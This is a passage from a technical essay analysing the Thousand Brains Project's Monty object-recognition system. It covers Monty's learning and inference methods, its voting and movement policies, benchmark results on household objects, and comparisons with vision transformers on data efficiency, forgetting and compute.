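Most of this resembles simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a family of methods that mobile robots have used since well before Monty to map an unfamiliar place while working out their own position on the map. In the same forum thread, a reader listed parallels between the Thousand Brains Project's design and SLAM systems that use cameras. Both combine sensor readings with information about how the sensor has moved, keep their observations in a common frame and reconcile conflicting estimates. A team member agreed that the similarities were deep. In 2019, Numenta's researchers had already compared their model of cortical grid cells to the algorithms robots use to find their position.

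Researchers had already applied these methods to objects as well as buildings. Leadholm and colleagues single out a 2014 system by Browatzki and colleagues, which treated recognising an object in a humanoid robot's hand as a localisation problem. That system compared large images of the object and estimated where the robot's viewpoint lay on an imaginary sphere around it, while Monty uses tiny patches and estimates a position on the object itself. In 2024 Suresh and colleagues combined SLAM with touch to reconstruct the shape of an object as a robot hand turned it. Their system did not keep the shape for later recognition, and because it relied on a neural network, it had to keep retraining on saved views to avoid forgetting what it had learned earlier in the same session.

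Monty's engineering contribution is to combine lasting models of objects, built from very local readings, with a design in which the modules holding those models share a message format and vote during recognition. Extending such maps to abstract ideas, as the theory proposes, would be a real departure from robotics, but the learning procedure doesn't indicate how to do it. Steps 2 to 4 need a measurable movement through space, and nobody has specified the equivalent for a concept such as democracy.

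In one respect Monty's learning was easier than SLAM. A robot that estimates its movements from the turning of its wheels makes a small error each time, and the errors add up. Correcting this drift is a large part of what SLAM is for. Monty calculates each movement from two locations that the sensor module has already supplied in body-centred coordinates. When the module adds the movements together, all the intermediate locations cancel:

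$$x^M_t = x^M_0 + Q^{-1}(x^B_t - x^B_0)$$

A bad reading halfway along the path therefore puts one point in the wrong place but does not shift the points that follow. The simulator could supply these locations directly, but a physical machine has to measure them. This is fairly easy for an arm bolted to a bench and much harder for a robot that walks around.

### What the experimenters supplied

During learning, Leadholm and colleagues gave the system each object's identity, which selected the model that received the new points, and its orientation, which was the $Q$ in the equations. The system had to build the map, but it didn't have to work out the identity or orientation itself. Roboticists would call this mapping with known poses.

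The researchers showed Monty 77 household objects one at a time in a simulator called Habitat, usually in 14 orientations each, six corresponding to the faces of a cube and eight to its corners. With only one object present, Monty did not have to separate a mug from the table or from the spoon beside it. A wider "view-finder" image helped position the sensor at the start, but the learning modules never received it. During learning, the eye-like agent followed its spiral and the finger-like agent followed the surface, regardless of what Monty had already stored. So this phase doesn't meet the third test of autonomous learning, which requires a system to use its existing knowledge to choose what to observe.

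The value of $Q$ needs to be accurate. If it is off by 10 degrees, a point 10 centimetres from the starting place can end up about 1.7 centimetres from where it belongs, roughly the width of a finger. Errors of that size in different sessions would give the model of a mug several overlapping handles.

When the module has to learn without labels, as the Thousand Brains Project intends, it adds new points to the model of whichever object it recognises, or starts a new model if it recognises none. Even then, the software usually clears the buffer when the experimenters present the next object, which is a weak form of supervision, according to the documentation. Without labels, recognition errors can also introduce errors into the models, because a module that mistakes a mug for a soup can will add a handle to its model of the can.

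## How the system recognises an object and decides where to move next

The experimenters gave Monty each object's identity and orientation during learning, but during recognition Monty has to infer both, along with the sensor's location on the object. It keeps a long list of guesses and scores each one as the sensor moves.

### From one reading to thousands of hypotheses

Each guess, or hypothesis, has four parts:

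$$h_k = (m_k,\; Q_k,\; x^M_k,\; e_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the object, $Q_k$ is its orientation, $x^M_k$ is the sensor's location in the object's reference frame, and $e_k$ is an evidence score. One hypothesis might be that the object is the mug, lying on its side, with the sensor on its rim.

The first reading creates the list. The sensor could be at any stored point on any known object. For each point $i$, the learning module calculates how the object would have to be turned for the stored surface to face the way the sensed surface does:

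$$Q_k = R^B_0 \,(R^M_i)^{-1}$$

The rectangular block from the earlier worked example shows how this works in two dimensions. Its model has a red point facing right at (0, 0), a blue point facing right at (0, −3) and a blue point facing down at (−2, −4). Suppose the block lies at an unknown angle and the sensor lands on a surface that faces up. This reading produces three hypotheses, one for each point in the model. If the sensor is on either of the points that face right in the model, the block must have turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. If it is on the point that faces down, the block must have turned 180 degrees.

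The module then moves the sensor and updates every location with the same path integration it used for learning, except that each hypothesis applies its own rotation:

$$x^M_{k,t} = x^M_{k,t-1} + Q_k^{-1} v^B_t$$

If the sensor started on the red point and moves 3 centimetres to the right, it should now be at (0, −3), where the model has a blue point with the correct orientation. The other two hypotheses put the sensor at (0, −6) and (−5, −4), where the model has no points, so one movement is enough to favour the correct hypothesis.

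Real objects produce far more hypotheses. In three dimensions, knowing which way the sensed surface faces still leaves the object's rotation around that direction unknown. The directions of curvature narrow this to two possible rotations, half a turn apart, because a line of curvature has no front or back. On a flat surface, curvature gives no information about the rotation, so the module adds hypotheses for several different rotations. With 77 objects in memory, it tracks thousands of hypotheses.

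The module calculates orientations from the reading, so it doesn't need a fixed list to try and can recognise a mug at an angle it never encountered during learning. Leadholm and colleagues compare the method to a particle filter, which robots use to track many possible positions at once.

### How the scores change

After each movement, the module looks for stored points near each hypothesised location and compares them with the new reading. This comparison changes the hypothesis's score by amounts given in the white paper *The Thousand Brains Project*. The match in surface orientation adds between −1 and +1, and the match in other features, such as colour, adds between 0 and +1. If the model has no stored point nearby, the score falls by 1.

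A mismatch in colour therefore can't lower a hypothesis's score, but a mismatch in shape can. Leadholm and colleagues justify this with the example of a heart symbol, which people recognise in any colour because its shape defines it. The white paper acknowledges that colour still matters indirectly, because a rival hypothesis that matches the colour gains more. The amount of curvature also counts as one of the "other features", so a surface that bends too sharply doesn't lower a hypothesis's score as long as it is in the right place and faces the right way.

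The table below is a simplified, invented example. The module has stored models of a white mug, a red can and a red bowl. The object in front of the sensor is the mug, now painted red. The table follows one hypothesis for each stored object, and all scores start at zero.

| Movement | Reading | Mug (white in memory) | Can (red in memory) | Bowl (red in memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Up the side | Red, wall still vertical | Shape +1, colour 0. Total 1 | Shape +1, colour +1. Total 2 | Shape −0.5, colour +1. Total 0.5 |
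| 2. Out to the handle | Red, well away from the wall | Shape +1, colour 0. Total 2 | No point nearby, −1. Total 1 | No point nearby, −1. Total −0.5 |
| 3. Down the handle | Red, well away from the wall | Shape +1, colour 0. Total 3 | No point nearby, −1. Total 0 | No point nearby, −1. Total −1.5 |

The can leads after the first movement only because its colour matches. The mug then overtakes it at the handle, where neither the can nor the bowl has any surface. If a wrong colour subtracted a point, the mug and the can would be tied at zero after three movements.

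### When the system stops

The module stops when the best hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. With a margin of 2, the example would end after the third movement. A larger margin makes mistakes less likely but requires more movements. If no hypothesis gets far enough ahead within a set number of steps (500 in the paper's example), the module gives its best guess. To save computing time, the module doesn't update hypotheses that have fallen far behind.

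Symmetrical objects need a separate rule. A plain bowl looks the same however far it is turned on its base, so several orientations will remain equally well supported no matter how long the sensor explores. If the leading hypotheses are all for the same object and the set of leading orientations barely changes for more than five steps in a row, Monty reports that those orientations are equivalent and stops.

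This rule affects how the researchers measured errors. When Monty reported several equivalent orientations, they calculated the error using only the one closest to the truth. A system that classed objects as symmetric too readily would therefore look more accurate than it was. To check for this, Leadholm and colleagues rotated the learned models into the supposedly equivalent orientations and measured how far apart their points lay. The models largely coincided, so the measure seems fair for these objects.

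### Choosing the next movement

Monty has three ways of choosing where to move during recognition:

- *Random scanning.* The eye-like agent tilts its camera at random. It uses what it senses only to reverse a movement that took it off the object, which it detects from a sudden change in depth. It can't see the far side.
- *Following curvature.* The finger-like agent moves as it did during learning, so it often returns to places that the model covers well. In one example it runs along the side of a mug and then follows the bottom edge.
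- *Testing hypotheses.* The learning module compares its two leading candidates and sends the sensor to a place where they differ.

Only the hypothesis-testing policy uses Monty's object models. Suppose that the mug is in the lead and a soup can is second. The module turns both models to their most likely orientations and lines them up at the point where it believes the sensor is. For every point on the mug, it finds the nearest point on the can. It then chooses the point on the mug whose nearest neighbour is farthest away:

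$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \min_j \; \lVert x^{\text{mug}}_i - x^{\text{can}}_j \rVert$$

Most of the mug's wall lies close to the can's wall, but the handle sticks out, so the sensor moves to where the handle would be. The can's score drops by one point if the sensor finds a surface there, and the mug's does if it finds nothing. If the can had the higher score, the same formula would pick a location on the can with no counterpart on the mug, such as the middle of the lid.

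In an example from Leadholm and colleagues, Monty first senses the handle of a spoon, which could equally belong to a fork. The policy sends the sensor to the other end, and the scores for the two objects quickly diverge. The policy can also compare two orientations of one object, for example to find out which side of a mug the handle is on. It needs no training or reward, because the developers wrote the rule in advance and the rule applies to any object Monty has already learned.

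The formula uses only distances between stored points. Two boxes of the same size with different labels would coincide almost everywhere, so the formula would give no reason to look at the part of the label that differs. It also uses only the top two candidates. A fuller method would estimate how much each possible observation would reduce uncertainty across the whole list, but it would require more computation.

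The policy takes over only occasionally, once a minimum number of steps have passed and the leading hypothesis has enough evidence. Between these moves, the agent goes back to scanning or following the surface. In a system with several learning modules, any of them can propose a destination, and the motor system chooses the destination proposed by the module with the most evidence per observation.

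### Voting

A learning module can recognise an object on its own, much as a person can by moving one finger over it. Several modules with their own sensors can do it in fewer movements by exchanging hypotheses, which the researchers call voting.

Suppose that one finger touches the rim of a mug and another touches the handle, and that each finger has its own module. If each module simply sent the message "mug", the two would agree whenever both felt something found on a mug, even if the parts were in impossible places. Monty's modules send locations as well. The sending module takes the displacement between the two sensors, $d^B$, rotates it into the object's frame and adds it to its own hypothesised location:

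$$\hat{x}^M_k = x^M_k + Q_k^{-1} d^B$$

The result is where the receiving module's finger should be if the hypothesis is right. The receiving module raises the scores of its own hypotheses that put its finger nearby. Many votes will point to empty space and have no effect. The calculation is the same as for movement, except that it uses the displacement between two sensors instead of one sensor's displacement between two moments. Voting can therefore replace some of the movements that a single sensor would have to make.

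The module scales its evidence scores to between −1 and 1 before it votes, and sends only its stronger hypotheses. The sensors don't have to stay in a fixed arrangement, because the displacement is measured again each time. In principle, a camera could vote with a touch sensor, but Leadholm and colleagues left that for later work.

### Tests on 77 household objects

The objects come from the YCB set, a collection that roboticists use to compare methods. It includes a mug, a bowl, cutlery, cups, tins and food boxes. Monty's answer counted as correct if its leading hypothesis at the end was the right object. Random guessing would succeed about 1.3% of the time.

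For the robustness tests, Monty used one learning module, the eye-like agent and the hypothesis-testing policy. The noise shifted each sensed location by a random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, tilted the surface directions by about 2 degrees, and altered the colour and curvature readings. There was no noise during learning. To test new orientations, the researchers turned each object to 14 random angles.

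| Test condition | Correct object | Median orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned orientations, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned orientations, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations, no noise | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, with noise, everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The result for new orientations is the strongest support for storing objects in their own reference frames. Monty's accuracy fell by less than six percentage points when objects were rotated to random angles, and its estimates of their orientation were usually close. Even in the first condition, the sensor took a different path over each object than it had during learning, so Monty couldn't succeed by replaying a stored sequence.

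In the last condition, every colour reading on every object was the same intense blue. Accuracy fell by 15 points to 73%, so the system had been relying a good deal on colour. The test was harsher than removing colour, because the blue added evidence for a hypothesis wherever its model had stored a similar colour. Reaching 73% on 77 objects under those conditions requires a good record of their shapes.

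Leadholm and colleagues also looked at which objects Monty scored as similar. Ten objects fell into groups that people would recognise as cutlery, boxes and cups, and a yellow cup ended up far from a yellow sugar box. The developers wrote the preference for shape into the scoring rule and gave the system a depth camera, so the grouping shows that the rule works as intended, not that Monty learned from experience that shape matters.

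### What the movement policies added

The researchers tested the policies with sensor noise and five new orientations of each object. Monty was more accurate, and reached a confident answer more often and in fewer steps, when it used the finger that follows curvature instead of the randomly scanning eye. But the finger could also travel round to parts of the object that the fixed eye couldn't see, and this may have contributed as much to the improvement as following curves did.

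Adding the hypothesis-testing policy to the finger raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The test used 77 objects in five orientations, or 385 trials, so the difference in accuracy amounts to three more correct answers, which is too few to show that the policy improves accuracy. Leadholm and colleagues point out that the finger was already doing well, and they expect planned movements to matter more on harder tasks.

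The developers also ran harder tests. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* compares results for ten easily distinguished objects and ten similar ones, such as the fork and the spoon. With noise and new orientations, the finger-like agent recognised all the distinct objects, typically in about 29 steps. On the similar objects it was right 91% of the time, needed about 162 steps, and had to use its best guess in 31% of trials. The difficulty remained even though both agents could use the hypothesis-testing policy to plan their movements. According to the documentation, similar objects are hard to tell apart when the policy doesn't bring the agent to the distinguishing features efficiently.

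### What voting added

For the voting tests, Leadholm and colleagues arranged the eye-like agent's sensors in a grid, so that they covered neighbouring patches and moved together. Each sensor had its own learning module, and every module could vote with every other. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps to recognise an object, while its accuracy stayed roughly level.

Part of this speed-up might have occurred without any votes. A system with several modules stopped as soon as two of them had reached a conclusion, however many it contained. With more modules, two are more likely to start in informative places and finish early. Varying the number of modules doesn't separate this effect from the effect of voting, but turning the votes off while keeping the number of modules the same would.

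The Thousand Brains Project's own benchmarks show mixed results for voting. On all 77 objects, with noise and new orientations, five voting modules took 66 steps and got 84.4% right, while one module took 149 steps and got 87.5% right. But the single module used better models, learned by the finger-like agent. On the ten distinct objects, the developers also tested a single module with models learned by the eye-like agent, like those the five modules used. Both setups recognised every object, but the single module took 36 steps and the five took 53. Voting seems to help most when there are many candidates to eliminate.

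Fewer steps also don't necessarily mean less computing. On the 77 objects, each trial took 843 seconds to run with five modules and 264 seconds with one. Voting would be most useful on a robot whose movements take a lot of time or resources.

The tests don't include two fingers moving independently, the case that best illustrates the idea. The modules had to recalculate displacements because locations on a curved surface shifted relative to one another as the grid moved, but the tests didn't require coordinating separate sensors.

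### How far the results carry

The main tests left out several difficulties that a robot would face in a kitchen, including clutter. In a separate test, the developers put other objects beside the target, and accuracy on ten distinct objects fell from 99.3% to 73.6%, even though the sensor always started on the target. If the sensor strays from a mug to a neighbouring box, the system treats the box's surface as evidence about the mug.

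Monty also depended on accurate depth measurements. The researchers' usual noise was added to the sensor module's output, after it had calculated the surface directions. In a separate test, the Thousand Brains Project added noise to the depth image itself, with a standard deviation of only 1 millimetre. Accuracy on the ten distinct objects was 72%, compared with 100% under the usual noise. Small errors in depth could tilt the estimated surface direction by more than 70 degrees. The developers attribute the problem to the sensor module and would rather improve it than make the learning module tolerate such errors. That approach is sensible, but a working robot needs both modules.

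The same benchmarks include photographs with depth readings from a tablet or phone. The developers scanned 12 real objects, let Monty learn the scans in simulation, and then tested it on 48 real views in each of five conditions:

| Test images | Correct object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 72.9% |
| Dark | 35.4% |
| Bright | 43.8% |
| A hand covering part of the object | 39.6% |
| A second object in view | 43.8% |

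The test with real images was hard for a system designed to move, because each trial offered a single view and some of the objects were alike. Monty scored 80% in a simulated test with the same limit on movement, and only about seven points lower on real images under ordinary conditions. Guessing would give about 8%, so a good deal of what Monty learned in simulation carried over. Poor lighting and obstructions lowered its score far more than the switch to real images did. The Thousand Brains Project lists a robot hackathon and work with ultrasound among its later milestones, but most of Monty's measured performance comes from simulation.

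Roboticists already have accurate ways to estimate an object's position and orientation. BOP's *YCB-V* leaderboard, which ranks programs on real images of YCB objects, lists several that score above 0.92 out of 1, and the top entry takes about half a second per image. These figures aren't comparable with Monty's, because the programs know in advance which objects to look for and have complete models of them. But since recognising household objects and their orientation isn't new, the case for Monty depends on how it acquires its models and on whether the same method can extend to other kinds of knowledge.

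### Does Monty choose its own observations?

During recognition, Monty passes the third test of autonomous learning in a limited form. The hypothesis-testing policy uses learned models to compute where to move next, and nobody specifies in advance that a mug's handle is worth checking.

This choice is easy to carry out in the simulator because Monty's sensor jumps straight to the chosen coordinates. Even the eye-like agent, which otherwise tilts from a fixed base, can move its base under this policy, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Policy* guide. A robot arm would have to find a path around the mug without knocking it over, and might arrive a few millimetres from its target.

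The larger gap is in learning. Monty can choose observations that help it tell known objects apart, but it doesn't yet use its models to choose the observations that would teach it the most about a new object. The Thousand Brains Project's *Model-Based Exploration Policy* proposes as future work that Monty use its models to decide which places to examine while learning. It would also record in more detail the places that distinguish similar objects, such as the heads of a fork and a spoon. The developers expect this to be particularly important when Monty learns without labels and has to discover for itself that two views belong to the same mug.

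## How quickly it learns and how well it remembers

The main tests of Monty's learning speed did not use its ability to choose where to look. Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with a neural network that receives each view of an object as a single still image. To make the comparison fair, they fixed Monty's camera in one place, let it only swivel, and switched off the hypothesis-testing policy, so neither system could look round the back of an object. They also left out sensor noise because it would not have affected the two systems comparably.

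The network was a vision transformer, a standard design for recognising images. It cuts a picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through layers that can update each list using information from all the others. The last layer gives a probability for each object, and during training, gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct object more probable.

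The researchers trained the network in two ways. The from-scratch version began with random weights. The pretrained version had already learned from 14 million labelled photographs in more than 21,000 categories, and the researchers then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the household objects. They gave the network a depth reading for every pixel and a second output for the object's orientation. To make it work well, they tried different learning rates, numbers of passes through the pictures and network sizes.

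### Learning from a few views

In the few-view experiment, the researchers taught the systems all 77 household objects and varied the number of views of each. They provided the views from the faces of a cube first, then those from its corners. They tested the systems on five new orientations of each object, chosen to be far from the learned ones.

After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, and the transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. Random guessing would get 1.3% right. After eight views, Monty reached 88%.

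Getting half the objects right from one view is impressive, since a new orientation can hide much of the side that Monty learned. Leadholm and colleagues point out that symmetry helps. For example, once Monty has learned one side of a tin, the same points fit any other side that looks the same, whatever the tin's orientation.

Monty was worse at working out orientation from so few views. After eight views its mean error was 46 degrees, even though the researchers counted only the trials in which it had identified the object. A few objects wrongly judged upside down can raise a mean a lot, so this figure isn't comparable with the median errors of a few degrees in the robustness tests.

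The from-scratch transformer needed 75 passes through the pictures to reach its best performance. With only one pass, it never did much better than chance. Leadholm and colleagues describe the single-pass network as the only one that received the same amount of data as Monty. But repeating the same pictures uses more computation without adding information about the objects, so the 75-pass result better measures how much a system can learn from limited data. The single-pass result matters for a machine that has to learn on the spot and can't keep its old pictures.

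The pretrained transformer learned to identify the objects about as efficiently as Monty, but Monty had a clear advantage in estimating their orientation. With fewer than 32 views per object, the researchers often found no settings that improved the network's orientation estimates. This isn't surprising, because pretraining on labels does little to teach a network about orientation: a photograph of a dog is labeled "dog" whichever way the dog is facing.

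### Two kinds of head start

Monty began the experiment with no models of objects, but its developers had already built in the geometry of three-dimensional space. The Thousand Brains Project says in its FAQ that this spatial bias greatly reduces the number of samples Monty needs.

The transformer had to learn that geometry from the pictures. Its pretraining didn't help much with depth, because the 14 million photographs had colour but no depth information. The researchers had to add an input channel for depth and set its initial weights to the average of those for red, green and blue.

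Leadholm and colleagues also left out data augmentation, the common practice of training a network on altered copies of its pictures, such as rotated, shifted or recoloured ones, to teach it which changes don't matter. They omitted it so that both systems would learn from the same views, but the omission disadvantaged only the transformer, because Monty already allows for rotation.

So the experiment compares two sources of prior knowledge at least as much as two ways of learning. Monty's built-in geometry takes little computation and works for any rigid object that a depth camera can see. Pretraining takes a lot of computation, but the same network can then learn to tell apart flowers or dog breeds, for which Monty's geometry would be much less useful.

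A transformer doesn't always need millions of photographs, either. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers that contained a single object. They built virtual copies of the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what an agent would see as it moved around, and trained transformers on the recordings, using the order of the images in time instead of labels. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise an object from different viewpoints.

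That experiment suggests that transformers seem to need so much data partly because they are trained on unrelated still pictures. An ordinary network can also benefit from movement when its pictures come from a viewer moving through a scene. The experiment doesn't show that a transformer could learn 77 objects from eight views each.

### Learning one object at a time

In the continual-learning experiment, each system learned the 77 objects one at a time, without seeing earlier ones again. After each object, Leadholm and colleagues tested the system on every object it had seen so far.

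Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over the whole sequence. The researchers attribute this to the growing number of similar objects it could confuse. The pretrained transformer, which they used for comparison because it was the stronger of the two, severely forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones.

The design of the test made forgetting almost inevitable for the transformer. It calculates the probability that a picture shows a mug from a score $z$ for every object it knows:

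$$p_{\text{mug}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{mug}}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

While every training picture shows a mug, the network can lower its loss by raising $z_{\text{mug}}$ whatever the picture contains, because the current task never penalises it for calling a spoon a mug. In the more usual tests of continual learning, each task contains several objects, so the network at least has to distinguish between those.

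Leadholm and colleagues did try to limit the forgetting. They stopped training on each new object once the network got 90% of that object's pictures right, because training to higher accuracy made the forgetting worse. They also considered masking, a common remedy that leaves the earlier objects out of the sum during training so that training doesn't push their scores down. But with one object per task, only $z_{\text{mug}}$ would remain in the sum, the probability would always equal 1, and the network would learn nothing.

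They did not report trying replay, the standard remedy of mixing some old pictures in with the new ones. Replay would have been easy here because the whole training set has only 1,078 pictures, but it takes up memory. Each picture contains about 200,000 values, so one saved picture of each object would come to roughly 15 million values, and the full set to 216 million. Monty stores about 4 million numbers after learning all the objects, which is an advantage over replay with raw pictures, though a pixel value needs fewer bits than a coordinate.

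The researchers defend their choice of one object per task by arguing that the world often works this way. For example, an animal learning about edible fruits doesn't usually find them side by side. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Flesch and colleagues in which people learned better when similar examples came together, whereas deep networks needed them mixed. This is a good reason to want a system that passes the test, but a weaker reason to leave out the remedies engineers would use on a network that had to take it.

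Monty could hardly have failed this test, because the experimenters supplied each object's identity and orientation, and learning one object doesn't change its models of the others. It should therefore end up with the same memory whether it learns the objects one after another or in a shuffled order. It can fail only by confusing objects whose models are alike. The experiment confirms that the software works as designed and that Monty can store 77 models without much confusion between them, but any program that stores its examples under separate labels would be equally safe from overwriting.

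### The objection about growing memory

Leadholm and colleagues anticipate the objection that Monty avoids forgetting by using more memory as it learns, while the transformer has to fit everything into a fixed set of weights.

The first of their two replies is that the transformer has about 86 million weights, while Monty has about 4 million parameters after learning the whole set. Monty's result therefore doesn't come from having more memory overall. But 4 million parameters for 77 objects is about 52,000 per object, and at that rate Monty would have more parameters than the transformer after about 1,650 objects. The transformer's weights also hold everything it learned from 14 million photographs in pretraining, which the comparison leaves out.

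More importantly, we can't tell from the size of a memory why it is stable. Some neural networks add new weights for each new task, and they also avoid overwriting old weights. To show that Monty's local learning rule is responsible for its stability, someone would have to stop its memory from growing and test whether the old models survive.

In 2021, Leadholm, Lewis and Ahmad built an earlier model that, like Monty, used reference frames and Hebbian learning. It resisted catastrophic forgetting with a fixed capacity, which supports the claim that local learning helps reduce forgetting. But it was a different program, and Monty has not yet been tested in the same way.

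As Monty learns more objects, it needs more computation to recognize them as well as more storage. It considers hypotheses about every object it knows, so the computation rises in proportion to the number of objects. In a forum reply below *Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project's announcement of the paper, a team member confirmed that the increase is currently linear. Going from 77 objects to the 21,000 categories used to pretrain the transformer would therefore multiply the computation by about 270. A transformer would need more outputs in its last layer, but the rest of its calculation would stay the same.

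The team member expects future learning rules to slow the growth by merging similar models and reusing parts, so that Monty could learn a wheel once and use it for many vehicles. He also suggests that Monty might later switch to a fixed capacity, with performance degrading gradually once it is full. He guesses that one learning module should store between 10 and 100 objects. He cites a 2019 grid-cell simulation by Lewis and colleagues in which performance began to fall above about 70 objects, although that number depends on the settings.

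If that guess is right, the experiment with 77 objects was already close to the limit for one module. A system that learned thousands of objects would have to spread them over many modules. The team member notes voting allows this, because two modules can agree that an object is a mug even if one has also learned hats and the other pens. The published experiments don't test how modules would divide up the objects, or whether the system would still avoid forgetting once each module had to make room for new ones.

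### What the learning cost

Leadholm and colleagues counted the FLOP that each system used to learn 77 objects from 14 views each. For Monty, they wrote software that tracked the operations as they happened. For the transformer, they measured the cost of processing one picture, $C$, and used a standard approximation that training on a picture costs three times as much:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 3 \times C \times \text{pictures} \times \text{passes}$$

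Monty needed about 528 million times fewer FLOP than the pretrained transformer, including its pretraining, and about 34,000 times fewer than the network trained from scratch. The paper misprints the second ratio as "34,0000", but its formula gives 34,000. Pretraining took 90 passes through 14 million photographs, while training from scratch took 75 passes through 1,078 pictures. Pretraining therefore took about 15,600 times as much computation, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is about 34,000.

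The same method shows how much the comparison depends on what is counted. The last two rows below are not in the paper but are calculated from its figures.

| What the transformer's bill includes | Cost relative to Monty |
|---|---|
| Pretraining plus fine-tuning | 528 million times |
| Training from scratch, 75 passes | 34,000 times |
| Fine-tuning only, 25 passes | About 11,000 times |
| Processing each picture once, with no training | About 150 times |

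Almost all of the headline figure comes from pretraining, and the calculation counts all of that pretraining towards learning one set of 77 household objects. That is appropriate only if someone has to pretrain a network just to recognise those objects. In practice, developers download a pretrained network and use it for many tasks. If we divided the pretraining equally among a thousand projects, the ratio for each would be about 540,000.

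Even excluding pretraining, fine-tuning takes about 11,000 times as much computation as Monty's learning. Monty is efficient because its learning rule takes very little arithmetic.

The count excludes the simulator that supplied Monty's views. On a robot, the equivalent would be the time and energy spent moving a sensor. FLOP also don't translate directly into time or money. Graphics processors do well on neural networks because they can apply the same weights to many inputs at once. The Thousand Brains Project's *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026), a talk about running such systems on different hardware, describes a thousand-brains system as a large set of different weights working on different inputs that scales differently from deep learning. A FLOP of Monty's work could therefore take longer to run, and what the ratio implies for a much larger system is a separate question.

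The researchers also measured how much computation recognition required. Monty might have been less efficient because of its long list of hypotheses, but it still achieved higher accuracy than the transformers for a given number of FLOP. It needed substantially less computation when it could move around the object and test its hypotheses. However, these tests used 77 objects, and Monty's advantage would shrink as the number of objects grew.

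### Fairer comparisons

The most useful missing comparison is with a simple method called nearest-neighbour classification. This method uses a pretrained vision network, with its weights frozen, to turn each training picture into a list of numbers, and stores that list with the object's name. To identify a new picture, it converts the picture in the same way and finds the closest stored list.

Such a system would learn each view in one go without overwriting anything, because the network never changes and each new view adds an entry. With a network like the one in the paper, the 1,078 entries would take up about 830,000 numbers, on top of the 86 million frozen weights. The 150-fold figure in the table would apply to the computation needed for learning. The system would also share Monty's weakness of a memory that grows with experience.

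The published results don't show whether it would match Monty's accuracy. The researchers tried freezing most of the pretrained network and training only its output layers, which didn't improve its performance. Still, frozen features can be very good for learning from few examples. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, a large pretrained transformer reached 84.86% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, using ten labelled pictures per category and a simple linear readout. That network was far larger than the one in the comparison, with training sets of up to three billion pictures. ImageNet also doesn't require a network to report orientation.

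A nearest-neighbour system would probably do poorly on orientation too, since it could only report the orientation of the closest stored view. A fairer comparison on that task would use a program that starts with the same kind of information as Monty, such as a point cloud (a set of locations in three dimensions) made from a depth camera's readings. The program could rotate each stored object to fit the cloud as closely as possible, then choose the object with the smallest remaining gaps. Leadholm and colleagues already used a similar measure to check whether Monty was right about symmetrical objects.

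Pretrained networks also exist for point clouds, and *Sonata* (2025) describes one that learned without labels from 140,000 of them. Its developers found that earlier methods tended to rely on low-level spatial features, so they obscured some of the spatial information to prevent this. A system that froze such a network and stored its outputs could be compared with Monty. It would start with knowledge of three-dimensional shape from its pretraining, as Monty does from the equations its developers gave it.

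If Monty beat these systems, that would be good evidence that reference frames and movement add something beyond stored examples and depth data. If it only equalled them, its learning speed would look like a general property of programs that store examples. The case for Monty would then depend more on how little computing it needs and on whether its design can be extended.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments or published a detailed critique of them. In the discussion below its announcement, the team said it was submitting the work to a journal. The code is public, so an outside group could add these comparisons without rebuilding Monty.

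### The paper and the announcement

The paper's claims are more cautious than those in the publicity. Leadholm and colleagues write that they are not mainly trying to prove today's Monty better than every other learning system. They call the restrictions on Monty's movement unnatural and say they compare it with transformers to put its results in context. The Thousand Brains Project's *Behind the DMC Paper* (2025) gives the team's internal name for the work as "Demonstrate Monty's Capabilities", which fits this more modest aim.

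In its forum announcement, the Thousand Brains Project wrote that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient. Both claims have some basis, but they draw on different comparisons. The efficiency figure compares Monty with the pretrained transformer, which roughly matched it at identifying objects from a few views. Monty identified objects more accurately than the transformer trained from scratch, which took about 34,000 times as much compute to train, a difference of between four and five orders of magnitude. Monty clearly beat the pretrained network at estimating orientation and at learning one object at a time, though the network was trained without replay in the latter test.

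The announcement also says that Monty learns with "no static datasets". Monty gathered its own readings by scanning, but the experimenters chose the 77 objects and 14 orientations in advance. The Thousand Brains Project has continued to present these results as central. In its December 2025 talk *Monty's Capabilities*, Leadholm covered rapid learning, continual learning, computational efficiency, robust inference and intelligent movements.

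### Which tests of autonomous learning this covers

The experiments bear mainly on the second test, learning from a continuous stream without forgetting. Monty passes an easy version of it. Monty learned objects one at a time and kept its models of earlier ones, but the experimenters signaled every change of object, and no object came back for further learning. In a kitchen, the same mug would keep reappearing among other things, and a learner would have to recognize it as the same mug.

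A learner that takes in a continuous stream must also correct itself. The learning rule that Leadholm and colleagues describe adds points and skips duplicates, but doesn't remove outdated points. If the handle broke off the mug, the model would still include it. People keep most of their old knowledge and can also revise it. An experiment in which nothing changes measures only how well a learner keeps what it knows.

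Learning quickly from few views is close to the speed comparison that Dupoux and colleagues recommend, but it isn't one of the four tests. The results provide no evidence on the first test, because Monty was given the labels, or on the third and fourth, because the experimenters chose the views and objects.

The labels also matter for forgetting. Without them, recognition errors would get into the models, and Monty was wrong about half the time after one view. One object could be split between several models, and the order of the objects would start to matter. A harder experiment would remove the labels, show the objects in a mixed order with repeats, and count how many mugs Monty registers as different.

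## What stands between recognising objects and learning in general

Monty recognises rigid household objects and estimates their orientation, and its developers don't claim it does much more. In *Help with space and poses*, a thread on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, DanML remarked that Monty looked more like an object-recognition framework, and a project researcher agreed that this was its current aim. The project's benchmark documentation lists what its tests don't yet cover: objects that touch or hide one another, objects made of parts, categories, distorted objects, objects in different states, object behaviours and abstract concepts. The team has since started working on objects made of parts.

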